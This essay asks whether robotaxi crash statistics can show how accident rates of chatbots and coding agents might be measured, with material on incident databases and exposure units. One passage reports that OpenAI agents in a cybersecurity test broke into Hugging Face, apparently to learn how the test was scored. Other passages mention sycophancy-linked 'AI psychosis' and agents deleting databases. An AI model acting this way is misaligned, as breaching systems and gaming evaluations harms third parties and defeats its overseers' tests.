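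Even if the crash rates of automated vehicles have leveled off, they could fall again. If airliner accident rates fell largely in steps, from one generation of aircraft to the next, then an early improvement followed by a plateau could be the first step of the same pattern. The next step could come with new sensors or a different kind of software. Unlike an airline, though, a robotaxi company can also change the cars it already has, so its steps could be smaller and more frequent.

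### The case that it is too early to tell

Comparing the two halves of Waymo's driverless record shows how it fits the older curves. If each doubling of cumulative miles cut the crash rate by 30%, the road average since 1923, the second half would have 0.40 times the crash rate of the first. At 16% per doubling, the average since 1901, the ratio would be 0.68, and with no learning it would be 1. The observed ratio was 0.82, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.10. That rules out the 30% rate, at least if learning started from zero with the first driverless mile, but it fits both the 16% rate and no improvement at all.

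The record for early cars contains far more events than the record for automated vehicles. Almost 18,000 people died on US roads in 1923 alone, so a single year was enough to show a real change. Jet airliners had few accidents in their early years, but their accident rate fell by at least 86% in a decade, which is easier to detect than a fall of a fifth.

So far, Waymo's record best fits a jump followed by something between a level stretch and a slow decline. The next doubling of its mileage should narrow that range. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach 542 million miles around October 2027. Its cars would have about 182 injury crashes over the added distance if the rate stayed level, and about 124 if it followed the 16% curve. A difference that large would have about a 90% chance of being statistically significant. If the count were near 182, the software might still be improving,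 but only at avoiding the small share of crashes that it causes.

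## What driving data can say about accidents with other AI systems

Few other uses of AI have a measured accident rate, so it is tempting to treat robotaxis as a preview of chatbots, coding agents (programs that write and run software with little supervision) and other general-purpose systems. The argument has four steps:

1. Automated driving is an AI technology in public use.
2. Its harm per mile is low or falling.
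3. Whatever made it so will also act on other AI systems.
4. Their accident rates will therefore be low or falling too.

Experts disagree about how similar self-driving cars are to other AI systems. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, an engineer who advised NHTSA, argues that the cars and ChatGPT rest on the same principles, because the cars guess the next steering input and ChatGPT guesses the next word. Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* describes arranging words and driving on public roads as fundamentally different. The argument can hold under either view, since cars and airliners have little in common mechanically and both became far safer. It matters more whether other AI systems face the same pressures and have the same opportunities to improve.

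The claim about harm per mile is only partly true. Waymo's cars already had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in their first published driverless miles, but nobody has yet shown a clear fall in that rate since. The driving data are therefore good evidence that a company can make an AI system safe before releasing it, but much weaker evidence that public use makes a system safe, which is what a company relies on when it releases a chatbot early and corrects it afterwards.

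### Eight conditions that driving meets

The features of driving that helped companies prevent crashes were different from the ones that helped outsiders count them. If a chatbot has no unit of exposure, such as miles driven for a car, nobody can tell from its accident record whether it is becoming safer, though that doesn't necessarily mean it is dangerous.

| Condition | Robotaxis | Chatbots | Coding agents |
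|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | Yes | No | Partly |
| Harm visible at once | Mostly | Often not | Partly |
| Natural unit of exposure | Miles | None agreed | None agreed |
| Compulsory reporting | Yes, in the US | Some serious incidents | Some serious incidents |
| Human rate to compare with | Yes | Rarely | Possible within a company |
| Permission before deployment | In some places | Rarely | Rarely |
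| Slow expansion | City by city | No | No |
| Nobody gains from a failure | Mostly | No | No |

A robotaxi company can choose which roads its cars use. *As AI enteres the real world* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones or closed lanes 13 times in two months, and Waymo could respond by suspending freeway driving. A chatbot company can't withdraw from risky uses in the same way, because the same product drafts birthday messages and checks treatment plans. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025) cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals deciding to adopt it. Coding agents have a narrower job, and automated tests catch many of their mistakes, but an agent that can run commands can also act outside its task.

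A crash happens at a known time and place, and someone usually notices, but harm from a chatbot can build up over months. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a review of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that emotional dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event that anyone could report. People soon notice when a coding agent deletes a database, but a security flaw it introduces may go unnoticed for years. A company is unlikely to correct a fault that nobody has traced to its product.

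Miles are a useful unit for accident rates because most driving carries similar kinds of risk. The AI Futures Project estimated that people had a few hundred million conversations a day with ChatGPT in 2025, and that Cursor, a coding tool, produced almost a billion lines of code a day. Both figures measure volume, but a conversation about a drug dose carries different risks from one about dinner.

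Some places now require companies to report AI incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents if their systems pose what the law calls systemic risk. But public databases still contain only incidents that someone has publicised or chosen to submit. Developers hold much fuller records of their own systems, and outsiders generally cannot examine those records.

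Human error rates exist for some tasks but are hard to match to what a chatbot does. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), researchers with opposing views of AI's future agreed that even in 2029 an AI system might fail to book a flight to Paris, whereas a travel agent would not send the customer to London by accident. They gave no error rate for either. A software company could make a better comparison by counting the outages caused by its AI agents and those caused by its engineers, using the same threshold for both.

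California can refuse or suspend a robotaxi permit, and US regulators review medical devices before doctors use them, but most chatbot updates don't need anyone's approval. In July 2025, an untested update to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and post graphic descriptions of rape for hours. The company took Grok down briefly, then restored it.

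The Grok update also reached all users at once, whereas Waymo adds cities a few at a time. But widely available AI isn't always heavily used. About 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Hours of use are a poor measure of possible harm, because one short session can affect a nationally important decision. In April 2025, journalists suspected that US officials had used a chatbot's formula to set tariffs, but the government denied it.

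People sometimes vandalise robotaxis, but hardly anyone profits from making one crash, and road hazards do not adapt to exploit weaknesses in a car's software. Fraudsters who profit from misusing a chatbot look for another method when a company blocks one, so corrections may not accumulate as they do in driving. Sometimes the AI system itself works around the safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

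### What Narayanan, Kapoor and Cummings conclude from driving

The best-known argument from driving is more about the pace of change and companies' incentives than about crash rates. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare driving software with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Driving software improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could handle more realistic conditions and so collect better data. This took more than two decades because safety limited how much companies could expand in each round. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit to slow other uses of AI in which mistakes could do serious harm.

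They also argue that safe companies tend to win. Waymo was cautious and leads the market, while Cruise closed and Uber sold its self-driving unit. They leave Tesla's case open. Four companies are a very small sample. If two of the four had left the market at random, they would have been Cruise and Uber one time in six. The way Cruise failed is better evidence than this count, because it stopped carrying passengers after California suspended its permits. But that example shows what a regulator can do when a company needs a permit, and most chatbot companies do not need one.

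Narayanan and Kapoor say social media went differently. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the product failed, and the company's reputation suffers immediately. Showing that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm is much harder, so companies had less reason to make their feeds safer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. In September 2025, they acknowledged in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that "AI psychosis" had surprised most observers. They link it to chatbots' excessive agreement with users. This kind of harm looks much more like the harms of social media than like a car crash.

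Their later work depends less on the analogy. Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that proposes measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that succeeds in 99 of 100 tasks is accurate, but its safety depends on whether the remaining failure is a harmless error message or a deleted database. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives resistance to self-driving cars, "despite their being safer than humans", as an example of people blocking progress. The evidence supports that safety claim for Waymo but not yet for every operator.

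Cummings draws more cautious conclusions from the same industry. She offers five lessons, and in a talk titled *Deploying AI* she applied them to any kind of algorithmic decision maker:

- Automation moves human error from operating a machine to writing its code.
- AI systems fail in ways that are hard to predict.
- Statistical guesses are no substitute for judgement when information is missing.
- Companies must keep a model up to date after releasing it.
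- A system's effects extend beyond its own task.

To show the need for maintenance, she cites a Cruise car that hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. The software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected lidar data showing its actual position. A fleet that moves to a city with unfamiliar buses could have the same problem, and a language model can be just as wrong about events since its training. As an example of wider effects, she describes a driver trapped among 20 Cruise cars that had lost contact with their control centre.

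These lessons apply to other AI systems more readily than a crash rate does, because they describe how failures happen rather than how often. Some of her evidence is out of date, however. She wrote that self-driving cars had about twice the human rate of rear-end collisions, but later data on Waymo do not support this. She recommends that agencies set operating boundaries for AI systems and issue permits. Other AI systems would then meet two of the conditions that driving already meets.

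### Why a low accident rate would not rule out a disaster

In an essay quoted by the AI Futures Project, Narayanan and Kapoor say that insurers can price car accidents from similar past events, but that AI risk has no useful set of past events. They consider published probabilities of an AI catastrophe to be personal judgements with little grounding.

The AI Futures Project, whose members expect AI to become far more capable within years, agrees that such forecasts are uncertain but disagrees that policymakers should give them less weight. It compares the situation to early March 2020, when some commentators doubted that the new coronavirus would cause a disaster because most alarming forecasts turn out to be wrong. Others saw that cases were growing exponentially and correctly expected a disaster. The example shows that a base rate can be a poor guide when conditions change, but it does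 not show that conditions have changed for AI.

The group also rejects the lesson about speed. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the group attributes the industry's two decades of development to software that learned inefficiently from data, a weakness that future systems may not share. It argues that the boldest users, not the most careful, will set the pace of adoption. Driving offers some support for this, since Waymo's caution did not stop Uber from testing the car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

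A catastrophe could be missing from the record just because the record is short. ChatGPT has been public for four years without causing one. If catastrophes occurred at a steady rate, four years without any would rule out only rates above about 0.75 a year, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next year would be 53%. The true rate may be much lower, but the absence of a catastrophe so far excludes very little. The calculation also assumes that the systems stay the same, when they are becoming more capable.

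A low rate of ordinary accidents does not show that rare, severe ones are unlikely. A car crash usually harms a few people, so a large fall in crashes is a large fall in harm. But if most of the harm from AI came from one incident in a million, a company could eliminate half of all incidents and leave the total risk almost unchanged. Robotaxis present a smaller version of this problem, because a whole fleet could share the same fault. Derek Thompson illustrates the concern about self-improving AI by noting that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets.

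Some critics think such scenarios distract from present harms. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) describes how public debate in September 2026 focused mostly on the Hugging Face break-in and a warning from Jacob Coxon, a departing Anthropic researcher, that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha argues that fear of rogue machines and utopian hype both rely on misleading metaphors. Driving data cannot settle that dispute, because even a large record of ordinary crashes doesn't measure the probability of a different kind of event.

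In their joint essay for Asterisk, the two camps agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until it can do virtually everything that top human experts can. The AI 2027 group's median estimates for that point ranged from 2030 to 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer. Both sides could treat driving as a relevant precedent until then, and they disagree mainly about how soon it will stop being one.

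### Incident databases count events without use

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, was inspired by aviation, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). Its founder, Sean McGregor, hoped that recording failures would make AI safer, as it had made flying safer. But aviation analysts also know how many flights take off. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists the information that this database and a similar one, AIAAIC, collect about each incident. The list includes the date, the developer and who was harmed, but not how much people used the system.

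The AIAAIC database had 1,009 incidents by September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). Without a measure of use, that count could reflect a dangerous technology or a very popular one. Similarly, if reports double from 100 to 200 in a year, harm per use could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. The factor by which it changed equals the factor for reports, here two, divided by both the factor for use and the factor for the share of incidents that get reported.

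| Change in use | Change in share reported | Harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Doubles |
| Doubles | None | Unchanged |
| Quadruples | None | Halves |
| None | Doubles | Unchanged |
| Quadruples | Halves | Unchanged |

The share of incidents that get reported could easily change this much. Seven submitters supplied more than 70% of the entries in the AI Incident Database, so the count might fall if one of them stopped contributing. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automatically groups news articles into incidents within a four-day window. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that articles about one incident can appear months apart, so the monitor may count it several times. News coverage also favours large companies and English-speaking countries.

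*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. Heavy use could explain that ranking, as it could explain Tesla's large share of reported deaths involving driver assistance.

Descriptions of incidents can still be valuable, as they are in California's disengagement reports. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) uses reported incidents to test categories of risk, despite the reporting bias.

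### What could take the place of miles

For a chatbot, the closest equivalent of a mile is probably a conversation of a particular kind, such as one about medication. For a coding agent, it could be a completed task or an hour of work. No single unit will suit every system, and each unit needs a matching outcome that someone can identify consistently.

Coding agents are a good example because companies can log the agents' tasks and the damage the agents do. Suppose a company counts every case in which an agent deletes or corrupts data that someone then has to restore. Some tasks involve live systems, where mistakes are more common, and others involve test copies.

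| | Year 1: tasks (millions) | Incidents | Rate per million | Year 2: tasks (millions) | Incidents | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live systems | 1.0 | 50 | 50 | 1.5 | 75 | 50 |
| Test copies | 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 45 | 10 |
| All tasks | 2.0 | 60 | 30 | 6.0 | 120 | 20 |

The agent is just as reliable as before on each kind of task, and only the mix of work has changed. Yet an incident database would show cases rising from 60 to 120, while the company could announce that its overall rate had fallen by a third.

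The mix of tasks also affects the comparison with people. Suppose human engineers cause 40 such incidents per million tasks on live systems and 5 on test copies, and do 80% of their work on live systems. Their average is 33 per million, so the agent's rate of 20 looks 39% lower. But the engineers would average 13.75 if they had the agent's second-year mix of tasks, and the agent's rate would then be 45% higher than theirs. Waymo's weighting by location corrects the same kind of error.

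The company would also have to separate tasks in which an engineer approves each command from those the agent does alone. Incident rates on approved tasks measure the agent and the engineer together, as Level 2 crash rates measure the software and the driver. The company would also have to account for task length. If the average task grows from one hour to four and incidents per task double, incidents per hour have halved.

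With a good unit for measuring use, an AI company could measure learning much faster than Waymo can. If a chatbot has 300 million conversations a day and one in a million causes a certain harm, the roughly 354 events needed to detect a 20% fall in its rate would occur in just over a day. If the harm occurred once in a billion conversations, this would take more than three years. Companies with such widely used systems therefore have enough data to measure all but the rarest harms, provided they can recognise them when they occur. Outsiders could check the results only if companies published both the number of harms and the amount of use.
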